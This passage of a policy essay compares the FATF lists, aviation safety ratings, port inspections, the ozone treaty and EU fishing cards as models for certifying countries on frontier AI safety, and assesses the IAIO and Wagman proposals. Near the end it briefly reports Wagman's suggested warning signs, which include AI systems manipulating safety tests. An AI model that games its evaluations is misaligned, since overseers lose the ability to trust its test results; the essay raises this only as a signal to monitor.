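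Banks have sources of information other than FATF's lists. Screening companies sell them frequently updated profiles of individual customers, and governments and international bodies publish many competing lists of risky countries. In 2022 the standard questionnaire that large banks used to vet foreign banks had 107 questions, none about FATF's lists. This is only weak evidence that banks don't rely on the lists, because a bank can look up whether FATF has listed a client's country without asking the client, and its software may already have done so.

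The belief that listing causes economic harm can be politically useful whether or not it is true. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes how businesses and civil society groups have used the threat of economic damage to press governments to comply. Governments have used the same threat to weaken domestic opposition to new laws. For example, a justice minister who has long wanted a stronger law can tell parliament that the country will be listed without it, and few members will be able to check the economics.

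The pattern that Morse found across countries fits both explanations. Countries that depend on foreign banks should comply first whether real losses or fear of them drives reform, because they lose most and have most to fear. A better test would compare countries that depend equally on foreign banks but lost different amounts after listing. If those that lost more reformed faster, that would favour Morse's explanation, but if the losses made no difference, Case-Ruchala and Nance's would look stronger.

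For anyone who wants to copy FATF, it matters a lot which of them is right. If fear is enough, a coalition could change other countries' laws with a threat that takes almost no money or effort to carry out. But such a threat would be fragile. Officials have good reason to take FATF's threat seriously because it is backed by more than two decades of listings and some very large fines on banks. A new list for AI would have no such record. If one country ignored it and lost nothing, others would see that they could do the same.

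### Does it reduce crime?

By FATF's own measure, countries' laws and institutions have improved greatly. In 2022 it reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory technical compliance with its 40 Recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. Compliance with some basic requirements is even higher. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 percent of states comply or largely comply with the requirement to criminalize money laundering.

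FATF's ratings of effectiveness are far worse. In the same 2022 review, 97 percent of the 120 countries it had assessed received low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing through banks and other private firms. Most of these countries had adopted the required rules for banks, but the evaluators found the rules weren't working.

Nershi cites leaked documents from HSBC's Swiss bank, which showed bankers helping clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers, which exposed banks and law firms that did business with corrupt officials and organised criminals. Field experiments have also found that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, and that wealthy countries were among the worst. This is a problem for market enforcement as well as crime control, because FATF's lists rely on banks in wealthy countries to treat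 risky customers with care, and many of those banks don't reliably do so.

Governments also recover very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized or froze less than 1 percent, and probably about 0.2 percent, of the money criminals laundered through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries had permanently confiscated about 1.1 percent of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014.

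These estimates show that tighter laws left almost all criminal money in criminals' hands, though they are rough because nobody knows how much of it there is. They also don't count deterrence. If a bank's checks persuade a drug trafficker not to use it, the rules have done some good even though the police have nothing to seize. The estimates are weak evidence about listing in particular, because the UN estimate relies on data from before the current lists began and FATF has listed few EU countries.

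To find out whether listing reduces laundering, a researcher would need to compare how much money criminals launder in listed and unlisted countries, before and after listing. Morse said in her Burkle Center talk that good data on this don't exist. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern flows through formal channels, not whether crime fell. Recorded inflows could also fall because a listing pushed payments from banks to cash couriers or cryptocurrency, which would make the money harder for police to trace.

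Terrorism is easier to study because researchers can count attacks. Morse said that countries suffer fewer and less deadly attacks after they adopt a comprehensive law on terrorist financing, but she cautioned that this is only a correlation. A government that passes such a law is probably also spending more on police and intelligence. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*, using a statistical model that included about half a dozen other factors, found that terrorism was still increasing three years after a country was listed. This does not prove that listing failed, because FATF is more likely to list countries where terrorists already operate, and the violence might have grown faster without the listing.

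Laws have improved more than results partly because they are easier to change and to check. A parliament can pass a law on terrorist financing in a few weeks, and a foreign evaluator can read it in an afternoon. To convict a money launderer, a country needs investigators who can follow accounts across borders, prosecutors who understand them, and judges who will rule against powerful people. Building this capacity takes years, and some of the politicians who would have to fund it may not want it to work. Results are also harder to evaluate, because few convictions could mean that the police are idle or that there is little crime. Morse notes that experts don't fully agree on what an effective system looks like.

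FATF has responded by asking countries for more than laws, as it did with Monaco. If effectiveness ratings now rise faster in listed countries than in similar unlisted ones, that will be better evidence that listing can change what officials do than any study has yet produced. However, FATF's own evaluators assign these ratings, and higher ratings would not show that crime had fallen.

A coalition enforcing an AI safety standard would have even less to measure. Money laundering happens every day, so seizures and convictions provide a partial record of it. The gravest harms from frontier AI would be rare or might never have happened before, so several years without one could be the result of effective regulation or just luck. The coalition would be tempted to judge countries by whether they had passed the right laws, which is the part of FATF's standard that governments have found easiest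 to meet.

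## Access conditions in aviation, shipping, ozone protection and fishing

Nobody has shown that FATF's lists reduce money laundering, partly because launderers hide what they do. Air crashes, unsafe ships and banned chemicals are easier to detect, and governments have made market access depend on safety or environmental rules in aviation, shipping and ozone protection. They have tried the same with fishing, where most violations happen out of sight. In all four fields, the threat of losing a valuable market has led some governments to pass laws and hire inspectors, but countries that sold little in the market have often done nothing.

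### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the standards for international aviation. It audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft, and publishes the results. It can't stop anyone from flying, but governments with large aviation markets can and do.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators Category 1 if they license and oversee airlines to ICAO's standards, and Category 2 if they don't. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists eight things its assessors look for, including aviation laws, qualified staff, regular surveillance of airlines and a way to resolve safety problems. A serious failing in one area can be enough for Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep the US flights they already have, but they can't add any, and US airlines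 can't sell seats on those flights as their own.

The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021 and restored it to Category 1 in September 2023. In between, it sent safety experts to Mexico several times to help the regulator fix the problems, according to FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). But the improvement may not have lasted. The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) reported in October that a new audit had found 21 gaps for Mexico to close by December. Mexico keeps Category 1 for now, and the FAA will make its final decision in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026).

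*Desaira México alertas aéreas* (Montañez Romero, 2026) reported that the auditors' main criticisms again included a lack of money, technical staff and training. Mexico responded by promising its regulator a bigger budget and 100 more employees, according to *México refuerza regulador aéreo tras auditoría de seguridad de EU* (Na’a, 2026). The FAA had also downgraded Mexico for about four months in 2010. Mexican airlines depend heavily on US routes, so the threat of a downgrade gets the government's attention each time, but it seems to lose interest once the rating is safe.

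The FAA has also downgraded a US ally. Israel was in Category 2 from 2008 to 2012, and International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1* notes that its airlines couldn't start new US services during that time. Countries with no US flights may seek a rating to get them. In 2026, the FAA spent five days auditing Kazakhstan's regulator. Comoglio's (2026) *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* describes the audit as a key step towards US flights by Air Astana.

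The European Union publishes a list of banned airlines. It bans some individually and others because their country's regulator is weak. The June 2026 update bans 154 airlines, including 126 from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, according to the press release in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). The European Commission acts on the advice of safety experts from the member states, who were unanimous on this update.

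Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the EU's first list of banned airlines in 2006 and stayed there for 20 years. Trager and colleagues describe how ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials after an ICAO audit in 2016. The EU ban remained for another decade. In its final push to end the ban, Kyrgyzstan's regulator suspended the licences of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026).

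Few other countries have got off the list recently. In June 2022 it covered 15 countries with weak regulators, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts new EU Air Safety List* (2022). Fourteen of them were still on it four years later, including Afghanistan, Eritrea, Liberia and Sudan. Tanzania and Suriname had joined them because their regulators lacked qualified staff and supervised airlines poorly. The list keeps unsafe aircraft out of Europe, but it has rarely persuaded or enabled a poor or war-torn state to build a good regulator.

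An airline banned from Europe can also keep flying at home. That endangers its passengers but poses little danger to people in Europe. A European ban on a dangerous AI model would protect them less, since someone abroad could still use the model to attack a European hospital's computers.

### Did access conditions make flying safer?

Trager and colleagues cite aviation as evidence that their plan for AI is feasible. They point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers rose enormously. The risk per flight therefore fell by far more than the number of accidents did.

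But for most of that period no government published ratings of foreign regulators. The FAA began its assessments in the early 1990s and has published the results since September 1994, fifty years after the comparison starts. ICAO began its universal audits in 1999, and the EU's list dates from 2006. A passenger's risk of dying has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s, so it had already fallen a long way before a country could lose access over a poor rating.

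Much else changed after 1944, when the world was at war. Jet engines replaced less reliable piston engines. Radar helped pilots avoid storms, and from the 1970s cockpit alarms warned them if they were about to fly into a hillside. Airlines trained crews in simulators, and investigators shared what they learned from crashes. Because a few manufacturers built most large airliners, many of these improvements reached countries with weak regulators as soon as airlines there bought newer planes.

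ICAO's common standards probably improved safety, but that would be evidence for having standards, not for enforcing them by denying access. Trager and colleagues themselves say that much of the safety effect comes from national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together, rather than directly from ICAO.

A better test would compare accident rates in countries that the FAA downgraded with those in similar countries that it didn't. This would be difficult, because fatal crashes are now so rare that a small country might go 20 years without one even under a bad regulator. The test would also leave out many of the weakest states. The FAA rates only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, apply to do so or share flights with US airlines, and since 2013 it has removed inactive countries from its list.

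### Ships in port

Every merchant ship is registered in a country, called its flag state, which is supposed to make sure the ship is safe. An owner can choose a flag state with low fees and lax inspectors, even if the ship never goes there. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, sets safety and pollution standards and audits flag states, but cannot punish them.

Ports provide a second check, since inspectors can board a foreign ship, test its equipment, examine its crew's certificates and detain it until the owner repairs serious faults. A detained ship earns nothing, and the owner may also owe money to the customer waiting for the cargo. Under the international conventions, ports must not give ships from countries that haven't signed better treatment than other ships, so a country can't exempt its ships from these inspections by not signing.

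In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to coordinate their inspections. The agreement now covers Canada and most of Europe. Its members share their findings and use them to place flag states on white, grey and black lists, which are unrelated to FATF's. A ship with a good record can go two years or more without a routine inspection, while a high-risk ship is due for one about every six months. If a ship with a poorly ranked flag keeps failing inspections, every port in the region can refuse it entry.

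Turkey was on the Paris blacklist in the early 2000s, and its shipowners relied on trade with European ports. The Turkish government tightened its inspections, and by the end of the decade Turkey was on the white list. This is better evidence of improvement than a new law would have been, because port inspectors measured the change on the ships themselves.

This system partly solves the problem of the careful airline with a bad regulator. A well-kept ship with a poorly ranked flag faces more inspections, but it can still trade if it passes them. A coalition could likewise test AI products from weakly regulated countries more often, without banning them all. Its inspectors would need enough access to test a foreign developer's models properly, and the developer's government may refuse that access.

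Shipowners can also escape a flag's bad reputation by changing flags. When Cambodia closed its register to foreign ships in 2016, after years of poor inspection results and scandals, their owners could move them to other registers. An AI developer that owns large data centres can't change countries as easily, but one that rents its computing power might be able to.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

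The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Each country reports how much of these chemicals it produces, imports and exports, and a committee of member countries reviews cases of non-compliance.

The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from those countries starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. They later stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country outside the treaty could avoid these bans by showing that it followed the same limits, so failing to sign did not by itself bring a penalty.

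South Korea was expanding its own CFC production, but it also exported cars, refrigerators and electronics to countries that had joined the Montreal Protocol. It joined in February 1992, largely to protect those exports. Every UN member state had joined by 2009, and *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article, credits the treaty with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

The trade bans don't account for all of this success. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, was developing replacements and stood to sell them once CFCs were gone. Rich countries also set up a fund in 1990 to pay for the switch in developing countries, and China and India joined the treaty after that. Because so many countries joined early, members seldom had to use the bans, so there is little evidence to separate the effect of the threat from that of the fund and the new chemicals.

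The members considered going further and banning products made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this wasn't feasible, because customs officers couldn't tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board. The broad import ban that Trager and colleagues propose for AI would raise the same problem, because a car designed with a model from an uncertified country looks the same as any other car.

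Measuring banned chemicals in the atmosphere helps to expose violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Scientists later used data from monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers and emissions fell. By contrast, no instrument can detect from a distance that someone has trained a dangerous AI model.

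### Illegal fishing

Since 2010, the EU has required imports of wild-caught sea fish to come with a certificate from the vessel's flag state that the catch was legal. The European Commission checks whether foreign governments control their fleets and waters well enough for the certificates to be reliable. If it finds serious failings, it can issue a yellow card, a formal warning that leaves trade open while the country makes reforms. If the country doesn't make enough progress, the EU issues a red card and bans imports of fish caught by that country's vessels.

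Sri Lanka, an important supplier of fresh tuna and swordfish to Europe, received a yellow card in November 2012. The Commission found that it had done too little to control its boats on the high seas, and the EU's ban took effect in January 2015. Sri Lanka strengthened its law and penalties and put satellite trackers on its high-seas fleet. The EU lifted the ban in June 2016.

Other countries have responded less, or only temporarily. Cambodia received a red card in 2014 and still had it a decade later. It sold so little fish to Europe that the ban cost it almost nothing. Ghana received a yellow card in 2013, satisfied the Commission in 2015 and received a second yellow card in 2021.

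The Commission can check a country's laws and certificates but can't observe most of the fishing. A crew can switch off a tracking device, transfer its catch to another vessel at sea or sell it in a country with looser import checks. Sri Lanka's trackers and penalties are therefore good evidence that the ban changed policy, but weaker evidence that it protected fish stocks.

By 2025 the Commission had given cards to more than two dozen countries, but not to China, which has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet. The EU buys a lot of fish from China, including fish that Chinese factories process for other countries, so a ban would be costly for Europeans too. An AI coalition would be just as tempted to spare its largest trading partners.

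Aviation has a different problem with powerful states, which may see a safety ban as political even when the technical grounds are sound. In 2022 the EU banned Russian airlines that were flying foreign-owned aircraft without valid safety certificates. The European Commission insisted that the decision "is not another sanction against Russia". The safety problem was real, but it arose because Russia had kept leased aircraft that Western sanctions required their owners to take back. Russia therefore had little reason to believe that the ban was purely technical.

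### What evaluations of treaties have found

These cases are few, and they may make access conditions look more effective than they are, since people write more about regimes that work. The review of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues is broader. The researchers searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for studies, according to Democracy Without Borders. One of the researchers told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that the studies with enough detail for a meta-analysis covered 53 treaties.

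The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so the researchers could not average the results directly. They converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If one study finds that a treaty cut child labour by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1, and another finds that a treaty raised trade by 10 percent, with a standard error of 5, both get a score of 2. The score shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance, but a small effect in a large dataset can score as high as a large effect in a small one.

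*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, unlike those on trade and finance. In those five areas, treaties did better if they included enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. A protocol published in advance, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, set out the plan to compare policy areas and types of enforcement, so the researchers are less likely to have picked these comparisons because the results were striking.

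The enforcement result supports the case for conditional access. If it is right, an AI body that only audited countries and published reports would probably achieve little. But two other results fit that case less well. According to Nautilus, trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms, so punishment doesn't explain their success. Treaties also appeared to have larger effects when researchers measured from signing than from later stages, such as when they took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may change governments' behaviour more than the legal process that follows.

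Governments also choose which treaties include enforcement, and they may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to obey. Those treaties would do better even without penalties. The sample is also small, covering 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers may have chosen to study unusual ones.

A bigger limitation for AI is that the review covers few measures of the kind that advocates of market access conditions want to copy. FATF's Recommendations aren't a treaty, the FAA acts under US law, and the airline bans and fishing cards come from EU law. Of the regimes compared here, the Montreal Protocol is the clearest example of a treaty that itself imposes trade restrictions.

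### How frontier AI compares

Four features help to explain why some of these regimes work better than others: how easy violations are to see, whether a regulator has to watch a few large producers or thousands of small ones, whether producers can comply by selling a safer substitute that does the same job, and whether the great powers agree on the rules.

Ozone protection had all four advantages, and frontier AI clearly has only one, a small number of producers. Even that advantage could be temporary, because many more people can run and modify an open-weight model than can train one.

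The most important difference may be that frontier AI has no proven substitute. A refrigerator maker could buy another coolant, and an airline can repair its planes. An AI developer can test its models and add safeguards, but nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe. A standard strict enough to remove the danger might require developers to hold those models back, and governments would resist that much more than they resisted a change of coolant.

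The great powers also agree less on AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that these powers have broadly similar interests in aviation but diverging ones in AI. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report mostly by researchers at Chinese institutions, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues treat ICAO and the IMO as useful models but say that AI governance can't simply copy them. Zeng and colleagues want a system centred on the United Nations and criticise export controls as a zero-sum strategy. These controls are among the main tools a Western coalition would use.

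| | FATF | Aviation | Shipping | Ozone | Fishing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can others see violations? | Rarely | Crashes yes, weak oversight through audits | Yes, in port | Yes, in air samples | Rarely at sea | Rarely, because training happens inside private data centres and tests can miss dangers |
| How many producers? | Thousands of banks | Hundreds of airlines, few aircraft makers | Thousands of owners | Few chemical makers | Very many boats | Few, because training is so expensive, but many people can run a released model |
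| Is there a safer substitute? | Yes, lawful business | Yes, well-run airlines | Yes, sound ships | Yes, for most uses | Partly, as legal catches may be smaller | Partly, because safeguards exist but aren't reliable for the most capable models |
| Do great powers agree? | Mostly, though FATF suspended Russia in 2023 | Mostly, except Russia since 2022 | Mostly | Yes, all joined | Partly, as the EU issues cards alone | No, because the US and China compete for the lead and disagree about export controls |

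## Proposals to certify countries for frontier AI safety

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries based on how well they oversee frontier AI developers, much as the FAA rates countries on their oversight of airlines. Their plan, which would make trade in AI depend on certification, remains the most detailed of its kind.

The plan covers only civilian AI and excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in private firms, and thought military arms control would take longer. But a government could keep its certificate even if its military trained a model more dangerous than any the country's firms had built.

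### What a certified country would regulate

Trager and colleagues sketch one version of the standards, in which a country would license frontier models, the firms that train them and the large data centres they use. A firm would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. It would tell its regulator in advance what data, training methods and hardware it planned to use. The firm or an outside tester would assess the model's risks, and the regulator would control who could use the finished model and how the firm protected it from theft and misuse.

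Firms that used more than a certain amount of compute would also need their own licence. To get one, a firm would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules on earlier models. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need licences too. Their operators could not supply unlicensed firms or projects, and would have to account for every advanced chip they bought and report customers who trained frontier models. A firm that wanted to hide a training run in a rented data centre would therefore need the operator to break the law as well.

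The thresholds for models and data centres are consistent. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. But 10²⁴ is now a low threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ as a workable international threshold if regulators also look for abilities well beyond those of earlier models. With a threshold of 10²⁶, a developer could train a model on the same 1,000 chips for almost eight years before it needed a licence.

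But governments can't just keep raising the threshold. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A threshold that rises with the largest models will soon miss cheaper ones that are as capable as the largest were when the rule began. Trager and colleagues would adjust the threshold as algorithms improve, which would probably mean lowering it and licensing many more models.

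Their plan also assumes that regulators could confirm which hardware a project had used. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute figures that firms reported themselves. Regulators could already check those figures against cloud companies' billing records, but the records don't cover a developer's own data centres. Meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough.

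### What the certificate would measure

The IAIO would check whether a country had adopted the standards in law and could reliably enforce them. Countries without the staff to inspect firms could ask the IAIO to do it for them. Trager and colleagues expect the review to include a test of outcomes, similar to the 11 outcomes that FATF assesses.

It is hard to say what those outcomes would be. FATF's evaluators can at least count suspicious transaction reports and convictions. An IAIO reviewer could count the licences that a regulator refused, but if one country refused two in ten and another refused none, the first might have a stricter regulator or just more careless developers. Testing the models wouldn't settle the question either, because experts have not agreed on a test that shows how safe a frontier model is.

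The World Internet Conference already grades countries' AI rules in tiers, based mostly on what governments have put in place. A country reaches the top tier for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, if it has rules on permissions, human oversight and traceability, and its regulators have taken action. It doesn't have to show that agents behave more safely there than elsewhere.

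*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) argues that certifiers need concrete, measurable norms. It notes that the EU hadn't finished the technical standards for its AI Act more than a year after the Act came into force. The paper's example, software that reads emotions from faces, is a much narrower product than a frontier model.

Countries also write their AI laws in different ways. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 127 prohibitions. France, Germany and Singapore rely only on absolute bans, while some other countries allow an activity under conditions. An agreement written for one approach doesn't fit the other well. Trager and colleagues would let each government choose how to meet the standard. No country would have to copy another's law, but reviewers would have to judge whether two very different systems were equally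 strict, and a government that failed could plausibly claim that the decision was political.

Trager and colleagues respond to doubts about measurement by proposing to apply standards only where states had reached enough agreement on them. Governments would settle the structure of the International AI Organization (IAIO) within six months of a global summit and develop the standards separately. To show that governments can move this fast, they note that 52 of them negotiated the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization in about a month in 1944. But those governments had decades of experience with aircraft and crashes. An IAIO created that quickly might at first be able to certify little more than that a country had a law and a regulator.

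Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. They argue that governments can constrain how firms develop and release frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If so, the IAIO could certify that a country made its developers run tests, restrict access and report incidents, without measuring how safe any model was. This is probably the most workable form of certification, though it can't guarantee that models are safe.

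Governments would also have to agree on the tests. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong expects them to keep arguing about where to draw red lines and where the test data should come from.

### What an uncertified country would lose

A participating government would allow the sale of AI products only if every country in their supply chain had a certificate. The broadest form of the rule would also cover ordinary goods, so a carmaker that designed its brakes with an uncertified model could not sell the car to members of the coalition.

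Trager and colleagues suggest tracing the AI with the kind of audit that the Forest Stewardship Council uses for timber. Each company that handles the wood needs a certificate, and certified companies trade only with one another. Such an audit helps when buyers can't tell certified products from uncertified ones by looking at them. Trager and colleagues add that digital marks can show who owns a file and whether anyone has tampered with it.

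These methods would solve only part of the problem. An auditor can compare how much certified timber a sawmill bought with how much it sold. An engineer who asks an AI model to improve a brake design buys no material an auditor could count, and may copy the answer into a drawing without recording its source. A digital mark might identify a copy of the model, but inspectors wouldn't find it in the finished brake.

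A coalition could avoid much of this difficulty by banning only models and AI services, whose sellers are easier to identify. Countries that export cars but no AI would then have much less to lose.

Members would also stop exporting chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. Certified countries could still be refused some of these exports, because governments already restrict them for other reasons. Trager and colleagues would borrow practices from the groups of states that control exports of missile, nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Members of these groups share information about sensitive exports and follow a "no undercut" policy, so that a buyer can't easily take a refused order to another member.

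The plan's export restrictions look more practical than its import restrictions, because governments could give each chip an identity number and keep a register of owners. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring this approach. In an appendix, they argue that trade law would probably permit both kinds of restriction.

### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Trager and colleagues' strongest version of the plan would require every certified country to write the restrictions into its own law, after some time to prepare. A member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would lose its certificate. These rules are meant to stop members from free-riding on one another's enforcement.

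Suppose one large country and nine small ones have certificates. Each small country does $10 billion of AI-related trade a year with the rest of the group, of which $6 billion is with the large country and $500 million is with each of the other eight. If one small country loses its certificate, each of the other small countries must give up $500 million of trade with it. A country that refused would keep that $500 million but lose the other $9.5 billion, so it would no longer save money by leaving enforcement to others.

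By the same arithmetic, one major exit could start a collapse. If the large member leaves, each small member must either give up $6 billion of trade with it or lose its own certificate and $4 billion of trade with the others. On trade alone, each would do better to leave too, and each departure would reduce the trade that gives the remaining members a reason to stay. Trager and colleagues warn that the agreement, if it survived such a cascade at all, could be reduced to a weaker version in which members choose whether to enforce.

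Trager and colleagues note that a similar requirement has worked well in some maritime rules. For AI, it would put the most pressure on small countries and the least on the large ones where the leading developers are based. It would also work only if the IAIO revoked the certificates of members that didn't enforce it. If members had to vote on whether to punish a major trading partner over whom it sells to, they would face the free-rider problem again.

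### Keeping international inspectors out of leading labs

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needs something like the IAEA for AI, according to Just Security. Such an agency would send international inspectors into AI labs. Trager and colleagues point out that nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only what countries without nuclear weapons declare. AI inspectors would have to start with the leading AI countries, which have the most to hide.

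The IAIO plan would keep secrets such as algorithms, data methods and training settings from international staff by leaving inspection to national regulators. American officials would inspect American firms, Chinese officials would inspect Chinese firms, and the IAIO would review the regulators. Trager and colleagues call the national agency a "firewall" that limits the information that reaches the international body.

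Secrets could still leak when the IAIO writes its standards. Suppose an American lab finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute. The licensing threshold should then fall to a tenth of its old level, but if the US government asked for that change, rival governments would learn that such a method existed.

Trager and colleagues reply that many useful standards don't require secret knowledge. An evaluator can check whether a model gives instructions for terrorism without knowing how the developer trained it. A regulator could also estimate how efficient a lab's algorithms were by comparing the compute the lab used with the model's test scores.

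For harder cases, Trager and colleagues would copy how the IAEA handles intelligence from governments. The agency shows the material to few staff, has them sign nondisclosure agreements and punishes leaks. Governments can also brief its director general in private. A state could also recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, although other states might then be less willing to adopt it. Trager and colleagues accept that these procedures would probably not fully solve the problem.

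The firewall also leaves the IAIO dependent on officials who may want their own country's firms to win. If a national regulator concealed a failed test, reviewers who couldn't enter the lab would struggle to discover it. Some governments might therefore want to inspect foreign developers themselves, and a coalition could make this a condition of trade. Trager and colleagues mention this option but expect it to be controversial and warn it could make the IAIO's certificate less valuable.

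Their plan also assumes that the leading AI countries have started to build regulators. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described the design of the American regulator as still undecided. One possible model was FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers. If the IAIO had begun certifying countries that summer, the United States might not have qualified.

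### Looser versions of the idea

Ho and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with the IAIO plan, proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization in the same year. It would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They cite ICAO, the IAEA and FATF as precedents, but they treat getting countries to take part as an unsolved problem. One of their more speculative suggestions is to offer members access to advanced AI. Countries that stayed out would miss this benefit but would not face a ban.

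Faveri and colleagues propose certifying AI systems rather than countries. Private certifiers would test each system, and international accreditation networks would help governments trust certificates issued abroad. A firm with a certified system would get easier access to foreign markets and wouldn't have to repeat the same tests in each one. Like other conditions on firms, certification would put no pressure on a developer that doesn't sell abroad.

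In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar uses FATF's history as a guide. The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and five months later published principles and a code of conduct for organisations working on advanced AI. Shankar points out that FATF also began in the G7 and now includes China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. He compares national AI safety institutes to each country's financial intelligence unit, which investigates suspicious transactions. He also wants regional bodies to adapt the global standards to local risks.

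Shankar doubts that FATF's lists would transfer easily to AI. He suggests that governments might instead limit access to advanced AI systems, or to the cloud computing behind them, in countries where they consider the use of such systems risky. The IAIO plan, by contrast, focuses mainly on where firms develop AI. Under Shankar's version, a country with no AI developers could lose access because of how its police or criminals used a foreign chatbot. He adds that the G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection.

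The Hiroshima process has not moved towards enforcement. The OECD's policy website, OECD.AI, invites developers to report how they manage risk. These reports make firms easier to compare, but firms that don't submit them face no penalty. According to Lawfare, the G7 now emphasises safety less and prosperity more. FATF's founders agreed that money laundering was a problem, though they argued about how to stop it. The G7 would have to regain similar agreement on AI before it could enforce anything.

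### Wagman's proposals

Shlomit Wagman chaired FATF's risk group, headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and evaluated other countries' compliance. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), she argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. States built nuclear weapons at sites that others could identify, whereas private firms develop AI and, like banks, rely on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world.

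Under her plan, governments would first agree on broad norms for the risks they all worry about. They would then turn these norms into criteria based on real-world results, because detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Independent panels of experts from government and industry would judge both companies and states. Those that met the criteria would gain market access and cooperation, while those that didn't would face growing disadvantages. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but thinks only a broader coalition such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

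Wagman's panels would judge companies as well as states, so they could let a careful developer in a badly regulated country keep its market access, which the IAIO plan can't do. But the panels would need to examine leading firms' models closely, and this brings back the secrecy problem that Trager and colleagues designed their firewall to avoid. Industry experts on a panel might also work for the firms they judge, or for those firms' rivals.

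Results are also a poor basis for judging the worst risks, because a catastrophe would reveal a country's failure too late.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and slow or pause specified kinds of development when the signs show danger growing faster than safeguards. Her examples include AI systems doing more AI research on their own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, and unusual jumps in computing power. She writes that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each side prefers to comply.

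Outsiders could see some of these signs much more easily than others. According to Ansari, infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, though power use alone isn't enough to tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. The other signs appear mainly in a lab's own records. If the trigger were AI systems doing half of a lab's research, officials in Beijing would have to trust an American lab's count, or the Americans would have to let someone in to check it.

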